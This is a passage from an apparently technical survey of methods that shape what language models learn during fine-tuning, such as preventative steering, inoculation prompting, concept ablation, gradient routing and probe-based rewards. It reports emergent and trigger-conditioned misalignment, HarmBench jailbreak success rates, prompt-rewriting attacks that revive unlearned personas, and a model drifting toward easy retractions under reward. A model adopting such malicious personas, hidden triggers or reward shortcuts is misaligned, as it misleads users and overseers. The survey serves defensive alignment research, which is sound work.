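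But it accounts for only part of the defence. If preventative steering worked solely by reversing this component, deleting the component would have brought the evil score back to about 90. The score rose only to 43.2, so about 70 per cent of the protection remained. Deleting the component without any defence left the score at 89.6, so the model can learn to be evil just as well through other directions. Goodfire had warned of the same problem when it deleted pirate directions from a gradient. Inoculation prompting did not depend on the component.

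The rest of the effect might come from changes to the gradient in directions other than the evil vector. About 65 per cent of the change that steering makes to the gradient lies along a single direction, but that direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with the evil vector. Grant and colleagues calculate that at most 8 per cent of the change lies along the evil vector itself, and they do not explain the other 92 per cent.

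Forcing the gradient is also no substitute for adding the vector. Forcing it away from evil for three passes instead of one pushed the activations far outside their normal range, and the model produced gibberish. Preventative steering normally avoids this because its push fades as the model adapts, but at a strength of 100 it caused the same failure.

### Predicting which vectors will protect

The gradient measurement takes a few hundred training examples and no fine-tuning, so it could show a developer in advance that a vector won't work. Grant and colleagues tested this with two traits, evil and sycophancy. On the untrained model, the evil vector pushed strongly against both traits, while the sycophancy vector pushed strongly only against sycophancy. The fine-tuned models showed the same pattern. At a strength of 5, the evil vector lowered sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, but the sycophancy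 vector lowered evil only from 91.7 to 81.4.

On a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the push along a pirate-speech vector reversed as the steering strength grew, and steering cut pirate speech from 95.2 to 2.5. The push along the hallucination vector already pointed away from the trait without steering, so there was nothing to reverse, and steering failed (99.2 to 98.5). These results predict what training would do, which few other results in this field do.

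The measurement is less useful for predicting how well a defence will work. The table gives trait scores after training, and the change each defence made to C beforehand:

| Model and trait | Undefended | Steering | Inoculation | Change in C, steering | Change in C, inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, evil | 91.6 | 32.8 | 31.6 | −0.034 | −0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 94.2 | 37.1 | 17.8 | −0.022 | −0.006 |
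| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 99.3 | 86.0 | 60.7 | −0.053 | −0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, optimism | 88.7 | 67.5 | 78.5 | −0.039 | −0.012 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pirate speech | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.075 | −0.038 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, capitals | 97.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.029 | −0.012 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, evil | 92.6 | 62.5 | 64.1 | −0.036 | −0.009 |
| Qwen3-4B, evil | 90.4 | 42.2 | 2.2 | −0.042 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, evil | 90.9 | 55.8 | 0.9 | −0.068 | −0.010 |

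Steering changed the gradient more than inoculation prompting did in every row, but inoculation prompting was often the stronger defence. Hallucination had one of the largest changes and the weakest protection. Conversely, steering completely blocked a seventh trait, answering in Spanish, with almost no change in C.

The matching in this table is rough because the calibration didn't work for optimism, pirate speech and capitals, so Grant and colleagues kept their default settings for those. On Llama, the steered model learned 97 per cent of the capitals and the inoculated one 83 per cent, so steering did less collateral damage. But the inoculated model's evil score was 0.9, against 55.8 for the steered model, which is a large gain for a loss of 14 percentage points on capitals. Raising the steering strength to 9 only brought the steered model's score down to 23.1.

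A usable vector can also be hard to obtain. Qwen3-4B refused to play an evil assistant in all 1,000 attempts, so the usual method produced a direction that separated refusals from ordinary answers. Adding that direction offered no protection. Grant and colleagues had to run another model's evil replies through Qwen3-4B to get a vector they could use.

### Where prompts fall short

Inoculation prompting depends on the model doing what the prompt asks. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, tested three cases in which the model doesn't: a cipher it had never learned, hate speech it refused to write, and sycophancy in a base model that follows instructions poorly. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods. Preventative steering handled the cipher and the hate speech but not the sycophancy. This is the best argument for using a vector, which can induce behaviour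 that the model won't or can't produce on request.

Across all nine of their set-ups, each with one wanted and one unwanted trait, the two methods struck different balances between suppressing the unwanted trait and preserving the wanted one, and neither was better at both. Both did better on average than removing the direction during training, which the next section covers, and than penalising the model for drifting from its original outputs. Riché and colleagues also tried replacing the vector with a small set of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted trait, which they attached during fine-tuning and discarded afterwards. This suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly than either method, including in all three difficult cases, but preserved less of the wanted one. The confidence intervals were wide. Still, if extra weights can replace the vector, the benefit may come from supplying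 the trait during training and depend little on supplying it as a direction.

Inoculated models can also keep the trait but show it only under certain prompts. *Inoculation Prompting* reported that models trained on insecure code behaved well by default but turned malicious when told "You are evil", and to some degree when told only that they write insecure code. Riché and colleagues found that even "You are not a malicious, evil assistant" could bring out the trait. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1 models were trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. They passed standard tests but gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the question had a similar educational framing. GPT-4o models showed almost no such effect.

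Part of the apparent protection comes from the change of prompt alone. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, showed that training with a fixed, arbitrary prompt can stop learned traits from appearing when the prompt is absent, including traits the developer wants. But the prompt's content also matters. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, prompts that asked for the trait cut misaligned answers in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7 per cent to 0.3 per cent or less, and outperformed placebo prompts. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) partly remedies the hidden triggers by mixing in clean examples with neutral or opposite prompts, which narrows the range of triggers and preserves more of the wanted traits.

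Suppressing a behaviour may not be enough. A sycophantic model that stops agreeing with a false claim should also give the right answer, but inoculated models rarely did so in *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*.

### Side effects that a knowledge test misses

The researchers who introduced preventative steering recommended it because it hardly affected general knowledge. In a follow-up experiment, they taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training cut-off. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6 to 93 per cent but also made it hallucinate more, perhaps because the model had no way to tell new facts from invented ones. Adding the hallucination vector during training returned hallucination to its original level and left accuracy at 79 per cent. Subtracting the vector after training reduced hallucination just as much, but accuracy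 fell to 37 per cent.

This seems to conflict with the hallucination row in the table above, where steering barely helped. The two experiments differ in at least two ways, either of which could explain the different results. The fact experiment used true facts, so hallucination was only a by-product of learning them, whereas the other dataset consisted of hallucinated replies. The fact experiment also added the vector at every layer instead of one.

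They also applied the method to harmless medical data, which had no bad trait to block. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their normal low levels to about zero, and scores on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, hardly changed. The one-dimensional example predicts these lower trait scores, because any added amount is an overshoot when the data don't call for the trait. Fewer hallucinations are welcome, but overshooting on a trait such as optimism could do harm. In the table above, steering left Qwen2.5-7B less optimistic than it was before any training (67.5 against 77.7).

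MMLU says little about safety. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, measured whether steered models still refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on hallucinated replies at strengths from 0 to 3. MMLU varied little and replies stayed coherent, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark, HarmBench, changed a great deal:

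| Model | HarmBench success, no vector | HarmBench success, ε = 3 | Hallucination score, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |

The hallucination vector affected refusal more than it affected hallucination. This side effect was good, but it may mostly have undone damage from the fine-tuning data, which seem to have weakened refusal. Tang and colleagues did not include a random vector for comparison, so the effect may not be specific to the hallucination vector.

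The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. On Llama, the share of HarmBench attacks that succeeded rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent. On the larger Qwen model, HarmBench results did not change overall, results on a second benchmark improved, and on a third the share of unsafe requests the model answered rose from 42 to 59 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller changes may be noise. The large changes show that a model's MMLU score can stay flat even when the method has changed its safety.

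### Adding directions the developer wants

Other researchers have added vectors during training to help a model learn. In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) computed a vector from the difference between a model's activations on its own answer to a question and its activations on the reference answer. They used the vector to rotate the activations slightly towards the reference during fine-tuning, and left it out at test time. The method beat ordinary fine-tuning in 11 of 12 combinations of three Qwen models and four datasets. On school mathematics, it raised the smallest model's accuracy from 59.1 to 64.1 per cent, while random vectors lowered it to 54.8.

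This seems to conflict with preventative steering, since supplying the difference should stop the weights from learning it. But the difference may mostly reflect the wording and style of the reference answers. The vector would then supply the style, leaving the weights to learn the mathematics. Chen and colleagues give a related reason, that the vector makes the reference answers look more like the model's own. However, the method is sensitive to the choice of layer. At the layer that worked for Qwen, a Llama model gained only 0.23 points on average, although other layers did better.

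Vector-Steered Policy Optimization (VSPO; Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses steering in reinforcement learning. GRPO, described in the previous section, can only reinforce what the model happens to produce, so if a developer wants expert-level explanations and the model never gives any, GRPO has nothing to reward. VSPO uses a steering vector to get the model to produce them.

Zhang and colleagues first had a stronger model rewrite answers in two opposite styles, and computed a difference of means from 200 such pairs. For each training question, the model then writes several answers at different steering strengths β, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. Each answer earns

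reward = correctness + αβ

where α sets how much the behaviour counts. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. With α = 1 and five correct answers worth 1 point each, the rewards run from 0.7 to 1.3, and the results are −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41. Training therefore favours the most strongly steered answer. If that answer is wrong, its reward drops to 0.3, the lowest in the group, and training discourages it.

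VSPO uses the vector to help generate answers but applies the update to the unsteered model, which has to learn to produce such answers without the vector. This is the important difference from preventative steering, which adds the vector while the weights change, so the weights don't have to produce the trait.

On two benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning, VSPO controlled four behaviours (level of expertise, expressed confidence, length, and resistance to misleading context) better than adding a reward for the behaviour, imitating a stronger model's answers, or guiding the model with text during training. Accuracy stayed the same or improved. Zhang and colleagues also proved, in a simplified model with a fixed list of possible answers, that the upper limit on the number of steps needed is lower for VSPO than for GRPO if steering shifts enough probability towards the best answer.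 This doesn't guarantee that VSPO is faster in any particular case.

The reward also depends heavily on the vector being right, because it is based only on how strongly the vector was applied, not on whether the answer shows the behaviour. If a vector for expertise also makes answers longer, as the formality vector did in the six-sentence example, VSPO will reward the extra length and train it into the weights.

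## Limiting which directions fine-tuning can use

Preventative steering adds an unwanted concept to the activations during fine-tuning so that the weights don't have to learn it. A developer can instead remove the concept from the activations, so that the model has to fit the training data without it.

### Projecting a concept out

Suppose a developer has found directions for a few unwanted concepts and made them the columns of a matrix U. The columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, which makes them an orthonormal basis. Projection removes everything that an activation h contains along them:

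h′ = h − UUᵀh

Uᵀh lists the amount of each concept, and multiplying that list by U gives the vector to subtract. In the six-sentence example from the first section, the first number tracked formality, the second tracked length, and sentence A had the activation (2, 1). Projecting out (1, 0) gives (0, 1), which leaves the length number unchanged. Projecting out the difference of means, (2, 2), would give (0.5, −0.5), which changes the length number too.

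Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) does this throughout training. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) takes candidate directions from principal components or SAE features. Someone interprets the candidates and picks those that represent unwanted concepts. During fine-tuning, the network projects these directions out each time it processes an example. After training, the model runs without the projection. CAFT doesn't change the training data, so it is useful when better data would be hard to write.

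### Blocking the activation or only the gradient

A developer could also leave the activations alone and remove only the part of the gradient that lies along the unwanted direction. This leaves the model different ways to learn the unwanted behavior than changing the activations does.

Take a network whose activation has two numbers, a for an ordinary concept and b for an unwanted one. The next layer multiplies them by its weights c and d, so the output is ca + db. At the start a = 1, b = 0.5, c = 0 and d = 0.4, which gives an output of 0.2, and the training data ask for 1. With a loss of ½(output − 1)², gradient descent pushes each quantity as follows:

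| Push on | Ordinary training | Gradient along b deleted | Activation along b projected out |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| d | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Deleting the gradient stops b from growing. But the next layer still receives b, so training raises d and the network makes more use of the unwanted concept it already has. Projection stops both b and d from growing. Neither intervention stops c from growing, so the network can still learn to produce the same output from the other number. Fel and colleagues analyse projection in a two-layer linear model because projection removes the concept exactly at one point, so the model can only counteract it by restoring the concept somewhere else.

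Goodfire's warning about deleting pirate directions from the gradient is one case of a general claim that the method "will eventually fail" if the model needs to learn the concept to fit the data. A model can't reproduce pirate text without learning to talk like a pirate, but some unwanted lessons aren't needed to fit the data, so the claim doesn't cover them. Goodfire names CAFT among the methods that inspired its own.

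### Emergent misalignment

The best-known example of a model learning something unneeded from fine-tuning is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit makes a model behave badly in general. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes how Betley and colleagues discovered it earlier in 2025 by training a language model to answer innocent requests with code that had hidden vulnerabilities. The model learned to do this, but also suggested self-harm and expressed racist and sexist views when asked questions unrelated to code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not arise with secure code or with insecure code framed as educational, although later tests described in the previous section found traces of it in the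 educational case.

So the model seems to learn something about who would write such code. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, express this as a mixture of personas:

P(reply | prompt) = Σ P(reply | prompt, persona) × P(persona | prompt)

Every example of insecure code looks like something a malicious programmer would write. Training on these examples therefore makes the model more likely to adopt that persona on every prompt, including prompts unrelated to code.

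Their method, GRASP, blocks this lesson in the gradient. The developer first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and looks at how each weight matrix has changed. The strongest single pattern in the change has the form uvᵀ, where v is a direction the matrix has learned to respond to and u is the direction it writes in response. (Mathematically, they are the top pair of singular vectors.) The developer then discards the trained model, starts again, and at every step replaces each matrix's gradient G with

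G′ = G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ

The strongest pattern should belong to the persona because the malicious tone is the same in every example, whereas the coding lessons vary from SQL injection to hard-coded passwords. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove a lower bound on how closely the strongest pattern matches the persona. If the persona's push is k times as large as the average push from the task, and the task is spread evenly over r patterns, the match is at least 1 − 2/(k√r), ignoring sampling noise, where 1 is perfect. With k = 5 and r = 25, the bound is 0.92. The assumptions won't always hold. In the capital-letters experiment from the previous section, the wanted skill was as uniform as the unwanted trait, so the strongest pattern might have been the skill.

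The experiments compared GRASP with CAFT on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They also tested deleting a labelled direction from the gradient, the difference of means between misaligned and aligned answers.

| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Misaligned, all answers | Writes vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | – | 84.8% |
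| CAFT, SAE features | 2.4% | – | 87.3% |
| Labelled direction deleted from gradient, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction deleted from gradient, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

In these figures, CAFT with principal components cuts misalignment eightfold, close to the tenfold fall that Casademunt and colleagues report. CAFT with SAEs cuts it by less than half. They also report no loss of performance on the training task, but these figures show a loss. The untrained model already wrote vulnerable code 39.9 per cent of the time, so CAFT with principal components prevented about a sixth of the increase that training would have produced. The CAFT rows appear to come from the original experiments, and differences in training may explain part of the gap. The counts are also small, since the evaluation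 uses 800 answers per model and 4 per cent is at most 32 of them.

Deleting the labelled direction from the gradient went as Goodfire predicted. It seemed to work for one epoch, when the model had also learned less of the task, and then much of the misalignment came back. GRASP also deletes patterns from the gradient, but the model's misalignment stayed at zero for three epochs. GRASP's effect may last longer because it takes its patterns from the path that training actually took and blocks them at all 448 places where the weights could change.

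*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), by contrast, reports that projecting a persona subspace out of the activations during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, while applying the same projection to the weight gradient changed nothing. The two findings are compatible if a direction that describes a model's behaviour is a poor guide to how its weights change. Grant and colleagues' results fit that reading, because removing the evil vector from the gradient hardly affected how evil their undefended model became.

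In two smaller tests, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues made the comparison fairer by also using GRASP's first run to find a direction for a CAFT-style projection. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, misaligned answers to general questions fell from 2.7 to 1.3 per cent with the projection and to 0.5 per cent with GRASP. But the projected model kept closer to the intended style of medical advice, scoring 2.85 out of 5 against 2.28 with GRASP. In the other test, they trained the same model on right-leaning financial posts from Reddit, which raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473. Projection lowered it only to 0.459, and GRASP to 0.397. The model gave better financial advice with GRASP than with undefended training (0.99 against 0.77 out of 5), but it had scored 1.69 before fine-tuning, so training on this dataset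 made its advice worse even with GRASP.

### Does it matter what is blocked, and when?

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that projecting out the persona subspace reduced broad misalignment to zero, while projecting out a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5 per cent. This suggests that projection does not work simply by making the model harder to train. The persona subspace overlapped with the direction for the model's normal assistant behaviour, but removing the overlap first did not change the result, so the projection does not seem to work by damaging that behaviour.

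*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) gives similar evidence from medicine. It fine-tuned ClinicalBERT while blocking SAE features. Blocking features for artefacts in the records improved the model's predictions, but blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse.

It also matters whether directions are removed during training or only afterwards. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) studied a model that had picked up a behaviour from training data that warned against it. Setting four SAE features to zero in the finished model left the rate of the behaviour at 88 per cent, while holding them at zero during fine-tuning reduced it to 0, with a modest loss of coding ability. It is unclear why features with no measurable effect on the finished model matter so much in training. In the medical-advice experiment, projecting out the direction only after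 training did reduce misalignment, to 0.3 per cent, but the model refused to answer 65 of the 800 general questions and its score for the intended medical style fell to 1.18.

Removing one direction from a finished model often leaves copies of the concept elsewhere. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) compared this method, called projection, with training a classifier on edited examples to ignore a misleading cue. On photographs of faces, the gain was 22.6 from projection and 70.6 from training on edited examples. The proposed explanation is that image models spread a concept over redundant directions.

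### Longer training

The closest thing to a long test of CAFT concerns a relative that uses a penalty instead of a projection. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad financial advice, after which about 40 per cent of its answers to general prompts were misaligned. They looked for SAE features at layer 20 that had changed, and steered with the most promising ones. They kept 20 features that could both make the original model misaligned and make the trained model behave better. Then they started again from the original model and added this term to the loss:

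λ Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

Here z is a feature's strength in the model being trained, z₀ is its strength in a frozen copy of the original model, and λ sets the size of the penalty. For features that weaken as a model becomes misaligned, z and z₀ swap places. The penalty is zero unless training shifts a feature's strength toward misalignment, so the model can still use the feature as much as it did before.

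After one epoch, a very strong penalty reduced misalignment to 2.8 per cent but made 12 per cent of answers incoherent. A weaker penalty worked better across six other datasets, including bad legal advice and vulnerable code. It cut misalignment by 93 per cent on average, but added 2.7 percentage points of incoherence and reduced performance on the training task by 4 per cent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu had chosen the features to penalise using only financial advice, so for these datasets the geometry predicted where misalignment would arise. Penalising 20 random features didn't help.

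Misalignment returned when training continued, reaching about 32 per cent after two epochs with λ at 3,000. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 features were still suppressed. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that freezing every layer after layer 20 did not prevent the return, so changes to those layers weren't needed for it. When they replaced the layer-20 activation of each generated token with the original model's, misalignment disappeared. The same signal was evidently passing through layer 20 along directions that the 20 features didn't cover. A second search found new features there, with about 0.6 times the steering power of the old ones. Penalising a combined set of 100 features kept misalignment lower, but a developer would have to repeat the search whenever misalignment returned along other directions.

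CAFT projects a direction out completely, so its effect may last a longer or shorter time than a penalty's, but nobody seems to have tested this. It looks less promising when the training examples openly display the unwanted trait. In Riché and colleagues' comparison, which used such examples, removing the direction did less well on average than preventative steering or inoculation prompting.

Mixing ordinary, well-behaved examples into the training data is a strong alternative that needs no directions. Kaczér and colleagues compared five ways of preventing emergent misalignment during training, including preventative steering, inoculation prompting and a penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs. Data mixing gave the best results overall, provided they chose the right examples. They picked examples to which deliberately misaligned models gave much lower probability than the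 aligned model did, and left out refusals, which had made the trained model less coherent. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's own comparison, their penalty beat preventative steering, inoculation prompting and the drift penalty. But they didn't test data mixing, and Kaczér and colleagues didn't test CAFT, so the most relevant comparison, between data mixing and limiting directions, is missing.

### Giving the unwanted lesson a place to go

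Gradient routing lets the model learn the unwanted lesson but decides where it will be stored. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply the gradient by a mask m that depends on the training example:

output = m × activation + (1 − m) × stop(activation)

The function "stop" passes its input on unchanged but blocks the gradient. The output therefore equals the activation for any value of m, while the gradient is multiplied by m. If m is 0 for most neurons and 1 for a chosen few, only those few learn from that example.

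In one experiment, researchers trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to keep it from learning about forests. They added spare neurons to some layers and applied the weight updates from stories that mention trees or forests mainly to those neurons. After training, they deleted the spare neurons and briefly fine-tuned the rest of the model on other stories. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this removed the model's knowledge of forests better than every alternative they tried, including leaving the labelled stories out of training. Leaving them out fails because the model still learns about forests from the unlabelled stories. With the spare neurons, much of what it learns from the unlabelled stories also ends up in those neurons and is deleted with them.

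Cloud and colleagues call this absorption, and saw it again in a 303-million-parameter model. They routed the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. The words most closely aligned with that number came to include Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, even though they had routed only "California" there. Increasing this number made the model write about California, so they had created a concept direction instead of having to find one.

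A gradient mask works here because the model can learn the material in the parameters the mask leaves open, and bypassing the mask would not reduce the loss further. However, the developer has to decide before training which parts of the network each kind of data will update. The forest model was trained from scratch, and the largest model in the unlearning tests had 0.7 billion parameters.

### Training only a small edit

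Representation fine-tuning turns the restriction round. The developer allows training to change only a few directions and freezes everything else. *ReFT* (2024) introduced the best-known version, LoReFT, which replaces an activation h with

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The r rows of R have length 1, are at right angles to one another, and span the subspace that the method may edit. LoReFT replaces the activation's current position in that subspace, Rh, with a learned position, Wh + b. If W and b are zero, the formula becomes h − RᵀRh, which is CAFT's projection with U = Rᵀ. With R = (0, 1), LoReFT can change only the activation's second number, so if W = (0.5, 0) and b = 1, the activation (2, 3) becomes (2, 2).

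For activations of 4,096 numbers and r = 4, one such edit has 2 × 4 × 4,096 + 4 = 32,772 parameters, four more than LoRA uses on a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at the same rank. LoReFT uses fewer parameters in total because it makes fewer edits. Ustaomeroglu and Qu, for example, applied LoRA to seven matrices in every layer, whereas LoReFT can use a single edit per layer, shared across a few positions in the prompt. LoReFT used 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA overall, and it beat all the methods it was compared with on a set of commonsense questions.

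Later work gives more support for the method's efficiency than for the control it offers. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) treats rank 4 as often enough and uses LoReFT as a competitive baseline on AxBench, where LoReFT had performed better than LoRA but worse than prompting. *HEFT* (2025) mentions that interference between skills required a further variant of the method.

The formula comes from interpretability research, where researchers test whether a subspace holds a concept by replacing an activation's position in it with the position from another input and checking that the output changes as the concept would require. LoReFT uses the formula without this test. It trains R, W and b only to lower the error on the task, so the subspace need not match any concept a person could name. A simpler version, DiReFT, removes the erasing step and the requirement that the directions be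 at right angles. It was consistently worse on the commonsense questions, but only slightly, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from making a small edit in the right place.

A small edit doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour, either. Kaczér and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning a 0.5-billion-parameter model with rank-1 LoRA in only a few layers produced emergent misalignment. Limiting the number of directions offers little protection if nothing restricts which ones fine-tuning uses.

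### Making a persona hard to reach

The methods so far control what a model learns from new data. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, September 2026) uses a direction to remove something the model can already do. Most chat models will act as a sycophant if prompted to. A developer can subtract the sycophancy vector while the model runs, but anyone who downloads the weights can skip that step. The paper's method, PACE, changes the weights themselves.

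They ask the model the same questions under two instructions, one for the unwanted persona and one for a good counterpart, such as an honest and supportive assistant. The difference of means over 400 pairs of replies gives a direction v, scaled to length 1, which then stays fixed. Training looks at a single activation h, at the last token of a prompt that asks for the bad persona, just before the reply begins. The original model's activation for the good version of the prompt, h₀, serves as a reference. The loss has two parts:

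erase = max(0, v·h − v·h₀ + margin)

anchor = 1 − cos(h⊥, h₀⊥)

The first part lowers the amount of the persona until it is below the reference by the chosen margin. The second part turns what remains of the activation after projecting out v, marked ⊥, towards the reference.

Li and colleagues compared PACE with six existing unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B. NPO was usually the strongest of the six. The forgetting score ranges from 0, when the persona dominates the reply, to 100, when the reply shows no trace of it. Utility is the average score on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. The original model scored 68.7.

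| Persona | Forgetting: original | Forgetting: NPO | Forgetting: PACE | Utility: NPO | Utility: PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 3.6 | 99.5 | 100 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| Hallucinating | 13.1 | 8.8 | 93.6 | 68.9 | 63.9 |
| Impolite | 3.7 | 49.0 | 100 | 68.7 | 63.8 |
| Apathetic | 41.2 | 99.9 | 100 | 65.1 | 64.3 |

PACE is much more consistent, but it loses 3 to 5 points of utility. For hallucination, the quality of replies also fell from 65.0 to 56.5 out of 100.

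The persona direction is only part of the reason the method works. In a test at one setting on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the full method reached a forgetting score of 59.2 for sycophancy, while the erase term alone reached 18.3 and the anchor alone 14.9. The anchor depends on matched examples of good behaviour, and a developer who has those could instead fine-tune the model to give the good reply to the bad instruction. None of the six methods it was compared with does that, so it is hard to say how much the geometry adds.

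A frozen direction works here, even though models often got around one during fine-tuning, because nothing in PACE's loss rewards the persona and so nothing pushes training to rebuild it along another direction. Some of the persona still survives. When another language model rewrote the prompt up to five times to bring the persona out, the forgetting score fell from 99.5 to 75.5 for sycophancy and from 90.5 to 70.5 for hallucination, while impoliteness stayed at 100. These attacks change only the prompt. Someone who has the weights could also fine-tune the model on sycophantic replies, which would reward it for bringing the persona back.

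## Turning readouts of representations into training signals

The methods so far change a model's activations or gradients during training. A developer can also use a representation only to measure what the model has written, without changing either. A probe scores each piece of writing, and ordinary reinforcement learning then raises the score. This could help most with behaviour that takes a lot of work to check. Checking a biography, for example, means looking up every name and date in it. If a model's activations differ between dates it knows and dates it has made up, a probe can do much of the checking with less work.

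### From a false claim to a reward

Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire applied this idea to hallucination in Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter chat model from Google, in *Features as Rewards* (2026). They use "feature" in the title to mean anything a probe can read from activations, and they didn't use SAE features.

They needed labels first. Gemma answered about 21,000 questions on medicine, law, history and other subjects, four times each. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out about 5 million checkable claims and searched the web for each. It found support for 65 per cent and marked 23 per cent as unsupported, which the researchers count as hallucinations. Gemma then tried to repair the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded the results. Only 15 per cent of the attempted corrections fixed the error. Prasad and colleagues trained four probes on Gemma's activations to imitate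 Gemini's labels, then used them in this loop:

1. The model in training answers a question.
2. One probe finds the factual claims in the answer, and a second estimates the probability that each is a hallucination. Claims at 0.7 or above go to the next step.
3. In a separate context, the model decides whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short continuation that does so. It makes 32 attempts per claim.
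4. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes each attempt. A third probe, for corrections, or a fourth, for retractions, uses the copy's activations to estimate the probability that the repair succeeded.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

The frozen copy also produces a written assessment of each attempt. An illegible attempt gets a reward of −0.2 and a vague one gets 0. For any other attempt, the reward is the probe's estimate, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. Retractions get 65 per cent of that score, because withdrawing a claim is easier than finding the right answer. Suppose the four attempts are a correction scored at 0.8, another scored at 0.3, a retraction scored at 0.9 and a vague correction. Their rewards are 0.8, 0.3, 0.585 and 0. Training encourages the first correction and the retraction, whose rewards are above the average of 0.42, and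 discourages the other two.

The discount alone didn't stop the model from mostly retracting hallucinations, which is easier than correcting them. After 60 steps, it successfully retracted about half of the hallucinations that the probes caught and corrected fewer than 3 per cent. A second adjustment, which lowers the reward for retractions whenever they exceed 40 per cent of the repairs, gradually shifted the model towards corrections. By step 360, it corrected about a sixth of the caught hallucinations and retracted just over a third.

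### Where the 58 per cent comes from

At test time, the system inserts each repair into the answer right after the mistake, often beginning with words such as "actually, let me check that", and the model carries on from there. With the best of 32 attempts at each repair, Prasad and colleagues report 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than in the original model. Their full results show how the number per answer falls:

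| Stage | Hallucinations per answer | Points of the 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, no repairs inserted | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained model, repairs inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 |
| Same, after subtracting successful repairs and adding false alarms | 7.4 | 13 |

Only the first 10 points come from the model hallucinating less when no repairs are inserted. Another 35 come from the effect of inserted repairs on the rest of the answer. Once the text contains a few corrections, the model makes fewer false claims, and slightly fewer claims overall (59 per answer instead of 64). The last 13 come from the repairs themselves. The final text would still contain 9.6 false claims per answer, though the model would correct or withdraw some of them shortly afterwards.

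The original model also becomes more careful after seeing repairs, so the fairest comparison gives it the same monitoring probes and inserts its own repairs. Prasad and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma on the repair data used to train the reward probes. In percentage points:

| System | Total reduction | Fewer hallucinations unaided | Effect of inserted repairs | Repairs themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
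| Original model with monitoring | 31 | 0 | 26 | 5 |
| Fine-tuned on the repair data | 39 | −1 | 33 | 8 |
| Probe rewards, one attempt per repair | 57 | 10 | 35 | 12 |
| Probe rewards, best of 32 | 58 | 10 | 35 | 13 |

(The paper prints the −1 as −0.01 per cent, but the total adds up only if −0.01 is a fraction.) Training on the probes' rewards therefore adds about 26 points to what monitoring achieves alone, and about 17 to what fine-tuning achieves, though fine-tuning was evaluated in only one run.

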